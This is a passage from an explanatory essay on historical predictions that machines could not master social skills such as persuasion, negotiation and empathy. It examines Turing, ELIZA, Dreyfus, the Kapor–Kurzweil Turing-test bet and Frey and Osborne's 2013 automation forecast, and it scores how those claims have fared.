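# Predictions that machines cannot master social and emotional skills, and how they turned out

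## The skills in question and what counts as a failed prediction

Since 1950, philosophers, computer scientists, economists and management consultants have predicted that machines would do badly at social skills such as working out what another person is thinking, negotiating, persuading, and comforting someone in distress. Many of these predictions are forecasts about jobs, while others are arguments that a machine can never truly feel or understand anything, whatever it does.

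In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) put persuasion among the skills that computers would not soon take over, though they expected truck driving to be automated. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems shifted people's political attitudes further than professional canvassers did. This result doesn't by itself show that the 2013 forecast failed. Frey and Osborne were writing about occupations over "the next decade or two", which runs until 2033, while the experiment tested only whether people are still better than machines at persuading strangers by text.

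### Four skills and the ability beneath them

Frey and Osborne took their terms from O\*NET, an online database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes what each occupation requires of workers. They grouped four of its entries under the name "social intelligence". For each entry, O\*NET gives sample tasks at low, middle and high levels, which illustrate the skills better than the definitions do.

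| Skill | Definition | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social perceptiveness | "Being aware of others' reactions and understanding why they react as they do" | Noticing that customers are angry at a long wait | Knowing how a coworker's promotion will affect the group | Counselling depressed patients in a crisis |
| Negotiation | "Bringing others together and trying to reconcile differences" | Justifying a changed work schedule to a manager | Agreeing a price with a wholesaler | Negotiating a treaty as an ambassador |
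| Persuasion | "Persuading others to change their minds or behavior" | Asking for donations to a charity | Convincing a supervisor to buy office equipment | Changing a jury's opinion in a complex case |
| Assisting and caring for others | Giving personal help, medical attention, emotional support or other care | Helping a coworker finish an assignment | Helping a patient find care at home | Caring for the badly injured in an emergency room |

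The levels matter when somebody claims that a machine has "mastered" one of these skills. One of the 2026 contests was fundraising by text for the charity Save the Children. Asking for donations is at the low end of O\*NET's persuasion scale, so winning that contest is little evidence that a machine could persuade a jury. But the scale measures how much persuasion a task requires, not how skilled the human opponents are, and the canvassers in this contest were professionals.

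Caring fits less neatly in this group because O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* lists it as a work activity, while the other three count as skills. It also includes physical tasks. A program that exchanges text can offer emotional support but cannot dress a wound, so a prediction that "care" will stay human may turn out half right for reasons unrelated to empathy.

All four skills draw on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends, and to predict their actions from it. A buyer who guesses that a wholesaler is short of cash, and so offers faster payment instead of a higher price, is using this ability. So is a nurse who sees that a patient is joking because he is frightened. How much each skill depends on it is less clear. People sometimes persuade each other with a good fact, without considering what the listener thinks,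 so a machine might be persuasive even if it is bad at understanding people.

### Four meanings of one sentence

The sentence "machines will never replace therapists" can mean at least four things, but most people would agree or disagree with it without asking which one is meant.

The statement that machines cannot replace therapists can be read as a skill claim, a prediction that machines will not perform a social task as well as people do. Researchers could test it with a trial in which some patients talk to a machine and others to a therapist, measuring how both groups fare. Comparing single written replies would provide weaker evidence, because therapy is a course of meetings over months and a good paragraph is only a small part of it.

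The same words can be a replacement claim, a prediction that employers will not automate the jobs built on a social skill. This can be checked against payrolls, vacancies, wages and caseloads. A replacement claim can prove right even if the matching skill claim proves wrong, since licensing laws, insurers or rising demand may keep therapists in work after a machine has equalled them. It can also prove wrong when the skill claim is right, if clinics decide that a worse service at a tenth of the price will do. Frey and Osborne recognised part of this difficulty. They wrote that many factors drive decisions to automate, that they could not capture them all, and that they would focus on what the technology could do. Their forecast is therefore a claim about jobs that rests on a claim about skills.

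A philosopher might instead mean that no machine can truly have empathy, however it behaves, and that a client who feels understood by one is mistaken. No trial can settle this in-principle claim, because the person making it already grants that the machine might behave perfectly. Arguments about consciousness and meaning do bear on it.

Finally, the sentence can be a preference claim, which predicts that people will not want the service from a machine even if the machine does it well. Simon Friis and James Riley came close to testing this directly in a working paper of October 2025. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with AI as it was then and again with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the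 Workplace*, public support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58% with the imagined AI. The promise of better performance made no difference for some occupations, including therapists, clergy and childcare workers.

That is good evidence that objections to machine therapists do not all rest on doubts about skill. It is weaker evidence of what people will do, because the participants were judging an imaginary machine, and supporting the automation of a profession is not quite the same as using the machine oneself. Records of which service people choose, and whether they stay with it, would be better evidence of that.

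People switch between these meanings, often without noticing. For example, someone might predict that a machine will never comfort the bereaved as well as a friend does, then respond to a successful test by saying the comfort "isn't real". That replaces a skill claim with an in-principle claim, which may be true but doesn't support the original prediction. Critics make the opposite mistake when they cite a chatbot's good ratings to refute a philosopher who made no claim about ratings.

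### When a prediction has failed

To be scored, a prediction needs a date, a named skill, a human comparison group and a deadline. The date matters because "computers cannot read a face" may have been accurate when it was written. The skill must be more specific than "the human touch". The comparison group matters because a machine may outperform some people but not others. Hackenburg and colleagues used several groups, including randomly recruited online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and canvassers, and a machine could in principle have beaten some of these and lost to others.

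Few forecasters supplied all four parts. It seems fair to fill in a missing part when the context makes it plain. For instance, Frey and Osborne named no comparison group for persuasion, but they were ranking occupations, so the natural group is the people who hold those jobs.

Four verdicts are then possible:

- **Failed**: before the deadline, a machine did the named task at least as well as the named people in a fair test. For a replacement claim, employers must actually have handed the work to machines, on a scale that shows in the job figures.
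- **Holding**: the deadline has arrived and nothing of the kind has happened. If the forecaster gave a range, such as a decade or two, a claim can be holding from the near end of it, and it stays open until the far end.
- **Not yet due**: the near end still lies ahead, and no machine has done it so far.
- **Too vague to score**: one of the four parts is missing and the context does not supply it.

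A claim that machines will never master a skill could be disproved at any time but can never be proved, so the best verdict it can receive is "holding". Frey and Osborne faced a similar problem with their own probabilities. They pointed out that one can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable only after somebody has computerised it, at some unknown point in the future. A long run of failures shows what those machines could not do, but it doesn't establish that the next one will fail. Some claims hold only because nobody has tested them, which is much weaker support than having passed a test.

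In-principle claims go in the last category. Some philosophers argue for them with great precision, but a claim that names nothing anyone could observe cannot fail in the sense used here. If the same author also concludes that machines will be unable to do some particular thing, that conclusion is a skill claim and can be scored like any other.

### What a large language model is

Most of the machines in the recent tests are large language models. These are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict how it continues, then trained further to hold conversations. A neural network consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects those in the next layer. During training, the network predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to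 reduce the error. Training repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts training a model on data with ordinary software engineering, in which programmers write the instructions by hand. The difference matters for social skills because nobody knows how to write down the rules for calming an angry customer. With a language model nobody has to, because the training text contains many examples of people trying to do it.

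The first stage of training, called pre-training, produces a base model that can continue almost any text but is poor at conversation. Given a letter of complaint, it might continue the complaint instead of replying. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and on human feedback, where people judge the model's outputs and the training rewards the kind they prefer. If a model has been trained to write replies that people like, a high rating from a reader in a test of empathy is close to what the training aimed at. The rating is less direct evidence that the reply helped the recipient.

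A model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the written instructions it receives before or during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade by supplying information, a strategy that had worked well in earlier research. Their results therefore describe those models with those instructions, and a less suitable prompt might have produced worse results.

### What makes a test fair

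If people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles are happier than people who see a therapist, they may have been happier to begin with. Randomised assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets which treatment, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured.

In the 2026 persuasion experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral subject, and they rated the policy again afterwards. The neutral chat was a control for changes in ratings that happen without any attempt at persuasion. Even with random assignment, the comparison can be biased if more people drop out of one group than another. In two of the four experiments, slightly more people left the human persuaders' group, so the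 researchers recalculated the results under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people and found that the AI still had an advantage.

Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. This helps because someone who has measured twenty outcomes can usually find one that makes a good story, and can come to believe it was the point all along. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four experiments but not the follow-up survey they ran months later, which is a reason to give the follow-up slightly less weight.

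What the judges know also matters. In a blind rating, they judge a response without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. Participants in the persuasion experiments did not rate written samples, but they were blind in a similar way, since nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. Nobody asked them to guess either, and some may have worked it out.

Blinding is important here because of the label effect, in which people value the same response differently when told that it came from a machine. A reader may mark down a letter of condolence just because they know a program wrote it. Researchers should therefore hide the label when testing a claim about skill, but to test a claim about preference they have to show it and see whether people still want the letter.

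## Early claims and counterclaims, 1950 to 2002

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a blind test of conversation that no machine of the time could have taken. He began with a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight, an interrogator questions them by teleprinter, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. People now use "Turing test" to mean a simpler version, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person.

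### Turing's list and his own forecast

In much of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing replies to objections. Some critics conceded that machines may do many things but insisted that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind or friendly, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, making someone fall in love with it, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

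The claims on the list need quite different evidence. Researchers could test whether a machine can make someone fall in love with it by asking that person. Most people who say that a machine cannot itself fall in love mean that it is impossible in principle. The claim that a machine cannot be kind could be of either type. Turing did not say who held these views or when they expected to be proved right, so all of the claims are too vague to score.

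Turing thought people reached such conclusions by generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, and each was designed for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, so people supposed that all machines had to be like that. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the limitations to the tiny memories of existing machines.

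The diagnosis explains well how someone might come to hold these beliefs on poor grounds. It doesn't show that the beliefs are false, since a hasty generalisation can still be correct.

Turing also noticed that many of these objections were about consciousness. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no mechanism could feel grief or be warmed by flattery, though it could "artificially signal" such feelings, which he called an easy contrivance. Turing wrote that if someone described how a machine might do one of the things on the list, critics would be unimpressed, because they thought any mechanical method was rather base. This turns a claim about skill into a claim about what is possible in principle. But Jefferson also made an optimistic claim about skill when he said that machines could easily signal feelings. Turing doubted this. He imagined an examiner asking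 a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and the machine answering that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He thought a machine that could keep this up would not be an easy contrivance, and the next fifty years of conversation programs supported his view.

Turing partly conceded the objection that a machine could not enjoy strawberries and cream. He wrote that the example might seem frivolous, but that a machine's inability to share such pleasures would make it harder for people and machines to be friends.

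Turing's own forecast was much more specific than anything on the list. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so Turing expected interrogators to still do better than chance.

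Turing's forecast failed because no program had reached his standard by 2000, though language models did so in the 2020s. He was right about the hardware, or too cautious, since ordinary computers could store a billion binary digits, about 125 megabytes, well before the deadline. But he was wrong to think that programmers would know how to use that hardware.

### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the first famous conversation program between 1964 and 1966. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained in detail how the program worked because he wanted readers to stop marvelling at it.

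ELIZA scanned a typed sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword had templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for building a reply from the pieces. One template for the word "you" matched any sentence in which "me" came somewhere after it. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It dropped the opening, swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to the front, producing "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled "admire" the same way, because it did not use the meaning of the word. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, similar swaps produced the reply "Your boyfriend made you come here".

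When a sentence held several keywords, ELIZA used the one with the highest rank. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on ELIZA's history, quotes Weizenbaum's explanation that he ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who talk about everybody are very often thinking of somebody in particular. ELIZA could therefore answer a complaint about everybody by asking who the user had in mind. Weizenbaum supplied the insight behind this shrewd reply and had to write it into the program by hand. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program made an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

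Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a therapist using Carl Rogers's method of encouraging patients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. The role suited a program without knowledge, because patients read understanding into a therapist's replies. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking.

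Weizenbaum was unprepared for how readily people did so. In the introduction to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in Computers and People (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began a conversation with it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. When he suggested examining people's overnight conversations with it, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Others took ELIZA as proof that computers could understand language in general, which his paper had tried to deny. He concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

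That seems too strong. A person can want privacy for what she types without believing that the program understands it, just as people keep their diaries private. These are also anecdotes from one university, and they include no evidence on whether anybody felt better afterwards. They do show that some people will confide in a machine while knowing what it is, which should have made anyone making a preference claim less confident.

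### What machines cannot do and what they ought not to do

Weizenbaum's book makes a moral argument and a factual one, which are easy to confuse. The moral argument is that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. No experiment could prove this wrong, because it isn't a prediction. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he granted that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may sometimes even reach correct decisions, but objected that they would always do so on grounds that no human being should accept.

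His factual claims, according to the extracts in Today in Science History, were that no computer "can be made to confront genuine human problems in human terms" and that a computer's intelligence, however great, would always be alien to human concerns. He set no limit on how capable such a machine might be, so these are in-principle claims. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, connects the two arguments: because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom, people should never let them make important decisions.

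Weizenbaum came closer to a testable claim when he wrote that he had thought it essential for a therapist to share in the patient's experience through empathy, and that without this one person could not help another at all. If the same holds for programs, a program without empathy should do its patients no good. A clinical trial could show otherwise, and researchers have since run trials of chatbot therapy with that aim. But Weizenbaum named no measure of help and no date. Weizenbaum (1967) had earlier taken a more practical view in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, arguing that absolute understanding is impossible for people and machines alike, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation.

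Kenneth Colby and his co-workers were the psychiatrists who alarmed Weizenbaum most. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) described their own program a month after the ELIZA paper appeared. Weizenbaum quoted their hope that a time-shared computer, one that many people use at once, could handle "several hundred patients an hour" in hospitals short of therapists. They said that the program needed more work before clinical use and that the method first had to prove beneficial. They still expected to need the therapist, who would help design and run the system and become "much more efficient" because he would no longer have to see patients one at a time.

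Colby's forecast gave a number but no deadline, so strictly it is too vague to score. Given a generous twenty years, it failed, because no such service had entered general clinical use by 1986. Chatbots now talk to far more than the several hundred people an hour he forecast. Colby and his colleagues underestimated the work needed to meet their first condition. They described a therapist as an information processor following decision rules and "rough empiric rules" about what to say. They admitted that building all of these into a program would be a considerable undertaking, and nobody managed to write the rules down.

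The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Weizenbaum also quoted, was similarly optimistic about computer psychotherapy. In 1975 he wrote that he could imagine rows of computer terminals, like large telephone booths, offering an attentive and well-tested psychotherapist for a few dollars a session. He conceded that no existing program was adequate, but added that one could say the same of some human psychotherapists.

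Moshe Spero, of the University of Michigan, took the opposing side in *Thoughts on computerized psychotherapy* (1978). He allowed that computers might match some of the mind's intellectual skills but held that empathy and sympathy were beyond them. He concluded, more narrowly than Weizenbaum, that a computer therapist may be undesirable where a patient's treatment depends on such feelings. This leaves room for computer therapists in other treatments, though evidence is needed to show which treatments those are.

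### Dreyfus on bodies and shared lives

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus explained in more detail than these critics did why a machine should be bad at understanding people. Many AI researchers of the time assumed that understanding consists of a large stock of facts and rules for using them. Dreyfus replied that facts mean something only within a situation, and that people are in situations because they have bodies, needs and purposes. They have also grown up among others who do things the same way, sharing what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a form of life.

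When a host remarks that it is getting late, guests understand that they should go home. A programmer could write a rule for this, but it would misfire if the speaker were waiting for a delayed train or were a child hoping to stay up for fireworks. Each exception needs another rule, and then a rule about when the exception applies, with no obvious end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they don't consult rules. In his view, they understand the remark because they have been tired and have been guests themselves, and because they learned manners by living with other people.

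Turing had addressed a similar argument in 1950. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, and gave the example of a traffic light showing red and green together. But he distinguished rules that a person can state and follow from laws of nature that govern behaviour without anyone stating them. A machine might behave suitably without explicit rules of conduct, and this is how neural networks trained on examples work.

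Dreyfus took that possibility seriously. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart argued that a network would generalise from its experience as people do only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions, and had a humanlike body. The 1972 argument, aimed at programs built from facts and rules, has held up very well. The 1988 version is riskier, because it implies that a learner without a body will make errors that people don't. It has no deadline and no threshold for how large the errors must be, so it cannot be scored as it stands. But any program without a body that reads social situations as well as people do would count heavily against it.

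### Affective computing

Until the 1990s, few engineers had tried to build the emotional abilities that the philosophers were arguing about. Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab was working on machines that could see and hear when she came to think that emotion shapes what people perceive and how they choose their words. She recalled in Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014) that emotion was not then a topic "anybody serious wanted to be associated with".

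In a history of the field, Picard (2010) recalled an isolated early invention, Manfred Clynes's sentograph, which measured small changes in the direction of pressure as a person pushed on a fixed button. The pushes showed characteristic patterns for joy, sadness, anger and other feelings. Picard turned such scattered efforts into a research programme with a 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, and a 1997 book of the same title. The report cited neurological studies showing that emotion is essential to human perception and thought. Picard inferred that computers able to recognise and express emotion would assist people better and might make better decisions. She also suggested that they might soon even "have emotions", a phrase she put in quotation marks, but this is too vague to score because she gave no date or test.

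*Affective Computing for HCI*, a paper on human-computer interaction, listed four practical aims: reducing users' frustration, letting them communicate emotion comfortably, developing the necessary equipment and software, and building tools that help people develop social and emotional skills. As evidence of users' frustration, the paper cited a 1999 survey in which 84% of help-desk managers said that users admitted to "violent and abusive" behaviour towards their computers.

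Some of the Media Lab's systems asked users to report what they felt, while others detected signs of emotion as people worked on a task. Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* described efforts to detect states such as confusion, interest, distress and anger, and a system whose responses appeared to relieve users' frustration. That last result is early evidence that a machine can improve someone's mood without anything like human understanding. But it falls far short of social perceptiveness as O\*NET defines it, which includes knowing why people react as they do. A program may correctly detect that a man is angry without identifying the cause, such as an insult from his brother.

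### The wager of 2002

Picard concluded that because emotion is important, engineers should build it into computers. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, started from much the same premise but concluded that computers would fail. In 2002 he bet the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

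KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the terms, which are much harder on the machine than Turing's five minutes with an average interrogator. A committee of three chooses the judges: one member for each side and a third whom those two select. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each, so that a single trial takes 24 hours of conversation. Any candidate may invent a life story. The computer must then meet two conditions:

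- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

If the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 3, for example, its median rank is 3, and it meets the second condition provided that two of the people have medians of 3 or lower. The computer therefore has to seem at least as human as most of the people. A session includes at least three trials, and the general rules leave details such as how to combine their results to the committee.

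Kapor gave his reasons in an essay on the same website, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). He accepted that a computer might get a perfect score on a college entrance test or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because those depend on storing and recalling facts. He thought the Turing test was different because a judge may ask about anything in human experience. People have bodies and know what things look, smell and feel like. Their emotions, which he considered at least as basic as thought, limit and shape what they can think. A computer has none of this, he argued, so a clever judge will expose it by asking about such experiences.

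Kapor had an answer to the objection that a machine might learn to talk about such experience without having had any. Kurzweil expected computers to gain much of their knowledge from scanned books, but Kapor argued that people learn mainly by experience, and that most of what they learn is tacit, meaning that they never put it into words and often could not. A machine could not get this unwritten knowledge from books, however many it read.

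Kurzweil, in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called this the essay's most compelling argument. He agreed that most experience is not book learning, but replied that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by observing vast amounts of human interaction on the web. He acknowledged that his side faced a further difficulty because a fictional past is harder to defend than a real one.

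The disagreement is about how much of people's unstated knowledge a machine can recover from what they say and write. Millions of people have consoled friends in letters and on web forums. Kapor's argument depends on such writing revealing too little for a machine that learns from it to satisfy a determined judge over two hours. That was reasonable to believe in 2002, because no program had come close to learning conversation this way.

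Unlike most earlier sceptics, Kapor named a task, a human comparison group and a deadline, and he agreed in advance on who would judge. The long interviews have already mattered once, when the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but he found the program lacking and did not claim the money. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims. Kapor's prediction is not yet due, though forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have put the chance that he loses at 85%.

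## Economists' forecasts that social skills would stay human, 2003 to 2023

Kapor based his bet on tacit knowledge, and a year later three American economists based a theory of work on the same idea. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wanted to explain why industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They argued that computers replace people in tasks whose rules can be written down and make people more valuable in other tasks.

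### Tasks with rules and tasks without

The economists began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched onto cards. They thought a modern computer was vastly faster but still did the same kind of thing, carrying out stored instructions that state what to do in every contingency. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following such explicit rules. Much of bookkeeping is routine in this sense, though it takes training. Most adults can drive through city traffic, but that task was nonroutine because nobody in 2003 could describe the seeing and steering in a program. The economists quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's general observation that "we can know more than we can tell."

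They listed persuading and selling among the nonroutine tasks, alongside medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others, and remarked that very few computer technologies could "form persuasive arguments". Persuasion fit their definition of nonroutine because a good salesman notices when a customer has lost interest and changes the subject, but can't explain what he noticed precisely enough for anyone to program it.

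This claim is about what programmers know, and it applies equally to persuasion and to deciphering a scrawled cheque, which was also nonroutine. If engineers found a way to build machines without writing out the rules, the argument would no longer apply to either task. Autor and colleagues allowed for this, writing that nonroutine cognitive tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization" and mentioning in a footnote that neural networks and other pattern-recognising software were under development. Their paper describes the computers of the time and makes no dated predictions.

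They expressed the theory as an equation for output, Q:

Q = (L<sub>R</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> × L<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>

L<sub>R</sub> is routine labour, L<sub>N</sub> is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters. Because the equation adds L<sub>R</sub> and C together, computers can replace routine labour one for one, but the equation has no such substitute for nonroutine labour. As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, which makes each hour of nonroutine work more valuable.

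If β is 0.5 and a firm uses one unit each of routine and nonroutine work, output is 1, and a little extra nonroutine work adds output at a rate of 0.5 per unit. If cheap computers raise the routine total to four units, output rises to 2 and the rate to 1. Additional nonroutine work, such as negotiating, is then worth twice as much to the firm, even though its negotiators are no more skilled than before.

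American data fitted the theory well. The economists combined official job descriptions with employment records and ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved. Nonroutine interactive work, which includes tasks like managing and persuading, rose from the 50th percentile of the 1960 distribution to the 62nd by 1998. Routine cognitive work fell from the 50th to the 44th. The shifts came mostly in industries that were computerising rapidly. This is good evidence about the late twentieth century, but it doesn't show how long persuasion will stay nonroutine, because the theory assumes that it is nonroutine.

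In another footnote, Autor and colleagues warned against assuming that a machine must do everything the worker did. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions although they could not verify signatures or make polite conversation, and customers did without the conversation. So a social skill may fail to protect a job even when no machine has that skill.

### Complex communication

Two of the three economists, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, put the argument to general readers in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They said people would keep their advantage in two kinds of work. Expert thinking meant solving problems that have no known procedure. Complex communication meant getting information from people, explaining it to them, or persuading them of what to do about it. A teacher does this when she sees from a pupil's face that an explanation hasn't worked and tries another.

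Frey and Osborne recounted that Levy and Murnane's book also described how hard it was to imagine discovering the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Its engineers used sensors and very detailed maps, and did not need to fully explain how a person judges a gap in the traffic.

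The mistake matters because the argument that complex communication would stay human also relied on the difficulty of finding the rules. After 2010, that difficulty was no longer a good enough reason to expect the same of social skills.

### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne accepted this lesson for most kinds of work. They argued that machines could learn nonroutine tasks from large collections of data if someone could measure success. For example, human experts translate United Nations documents into six languages, so Google could compare a program's translations with theirs and improve the program. They concluded that, with enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task unless it involved a "bottleneck", a kind of problem that engineers did not yet know how to solve.

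In 2013, Frey and Osborne identified three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, such as finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered home; creative intelligence; and social intelligence. They judged that machines could take over legal writing and truck driving, both classed as nonroutine in 2003, but still not persuasion.

Frey and Osborne's evidence about social intelligence fills about a page. They wrote that recognising natural emotion in real time was still a challenging problem, and that responding to it intelligently was even harder. They added that computers had difficulty even with social interaction by text alone, citing the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition in which no program had yet convinced the judges that it was human. They thought this was largely because programs would have to be given common sense, which people have but find hard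 to articulate.

That explanation returns to the 2003 argument, which they had just abandoned for driving and translation. If a program can learn to translate from examples, without anybody spelling out what translators know, perhaps it can learn to converse the same way. The web already held an enormous number of examples of conversation, and Kurzweil had made roughly this point to Kapor in 2002.

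In 2013 nobody had shown that a program could learn social skills from writing, and a reply to a grieving friend is much harder to score than a translation. The Loebner results were sound evidence about the chatbots of the day but weak evidence about programs built differently, and a program that learned from writing would have its best chance in text.

Frey and Osborne expected the bottlenecks to hold "over the next decade or two", which means until some time between 2023 and 2033. But in a passage on the limits of their method, they said they avoided predicting how many years the bottlenecks would take to overcome, which isn't entirely consistent with expecting them to last at least ten. The stated range is still the best guide to what they meant, although they restated the forecast in 2023, after chatbots had become popular.

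### Seventy labels and 702 occupations

The paper is best known for its estimate that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne reached that figure, and their low risk estimates for social occupations, in three steps.

They first read O\*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about labelling. Cashiers, dishwashers and taxi drivers got a 1. Clergy, registered nurses, childcare workers, and marriage and family therapists got a 0.

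They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET scores. Three concerned perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces. Two concerned creativity: originality and knowledge of the fine arts. They grouped the other four as social intelligence.

Finally, a program called a Gaussian process classifier looked for a pattern connecting the nine scores with the labels. It works with a hidden measure of how automatable an occupation is, f, and turns it into a probability:

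P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−f</sup>)

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of about 1.2 gives 0.77, and an f of about −1.5 gives 0.18. The classifier assumes that occupations with similar scores have similar values of f, so an unlabelled occupation's probability depends mainly on the labelled occupations that resemble it. An occupation unlike any of them gets a probability near 0.5. The relationship between the scores and f need not be linear. For example, persuasion could matter a great deal in jobs that require originality and hardly at all in others. The classifier produced a probability for all 702 occupations, including the 70 with labels.

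| Occupation | Label given by hand | Published probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational therapists | None | 0.0028 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 0 | 0.014 |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | None | 0.06 |
| Public relations specialists | None | 0.18 |
| Dishwashers | 1 | 0.77 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 |
| Telemarketers | None | 0.99 |

Frey and Osborne illustrated the social bottleneck by comparing public relations specialists, whose work takes a lot of social intelligence, with dishwashers. They estimated the probability of automation at 0.18 for the specialists and 0.77 for the dishwashers. The researchers had already hand-labelled dishwashers as automatable, which makes the contrast a little less impressive. The probabilities refer to full automation of an occupation, so automating most of a public relations specialist's writing would not show that 0.18 was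 too low.

Frey and Osborne ranked telemarketing as the most automatable occupation of all, although telemarketers persuade strangers for a living. They explained that some sales jobs involve dealing with people without requiring a high degree of social intelligence. That seems reasonable, since telemarketers often work from a script. The forecast was therefore narrower than "persuasion will stay human". A machine that outsells telemarketers would be consistent with the forecast. To count against it, a machine would have to do the work of people such as mediators, public relations specialists or sales managers.

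### What an accuracy score of nearly 0.9 proves

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this 100 times with different halves and measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 than to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Their classifier averaged 0.894, compared with 0.827 for a simpler, linear model.

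The classifier was therefore good at predicting how these researchers would label a job. The test compared its answers only with their labels, which were opinions formed in 2013. It could not have used real outcomes, because there weren't any yet. Frey and Osborne correctly wrote that the result showed their judgements to be "systematically and consistently related" to the O\*NET scores. But they also called it accurate classification, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for accurate forecasting.

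A team doing the same exercise in 2003, after reading Autor and colleagues, would have given a 0 to truck drivers and other workers who steer through unpredictable surroundings. A classifier trained on half of the team's labels might have predicted the other half extremely well. By Frey and Osborne's own account, it would still have been wrong about driving, because a classifier can learn consistent mistakes in its training labels.

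Frey and Osborne allowed for mistakes by treating each label as a noisy reading of the truth, so that the pattern across other occupations could overrule an odd one. This seems to have happened with waiters, whom they labelled 0 by hand and the classifier placed at 0.94. But the method can only correct labels that stand out from the rest. If all the researchers overestimated how hard persuasion is for a machine, they would have labelled many socially demanding jobs 0, and the classifier would have learned that error as part of the pattern.

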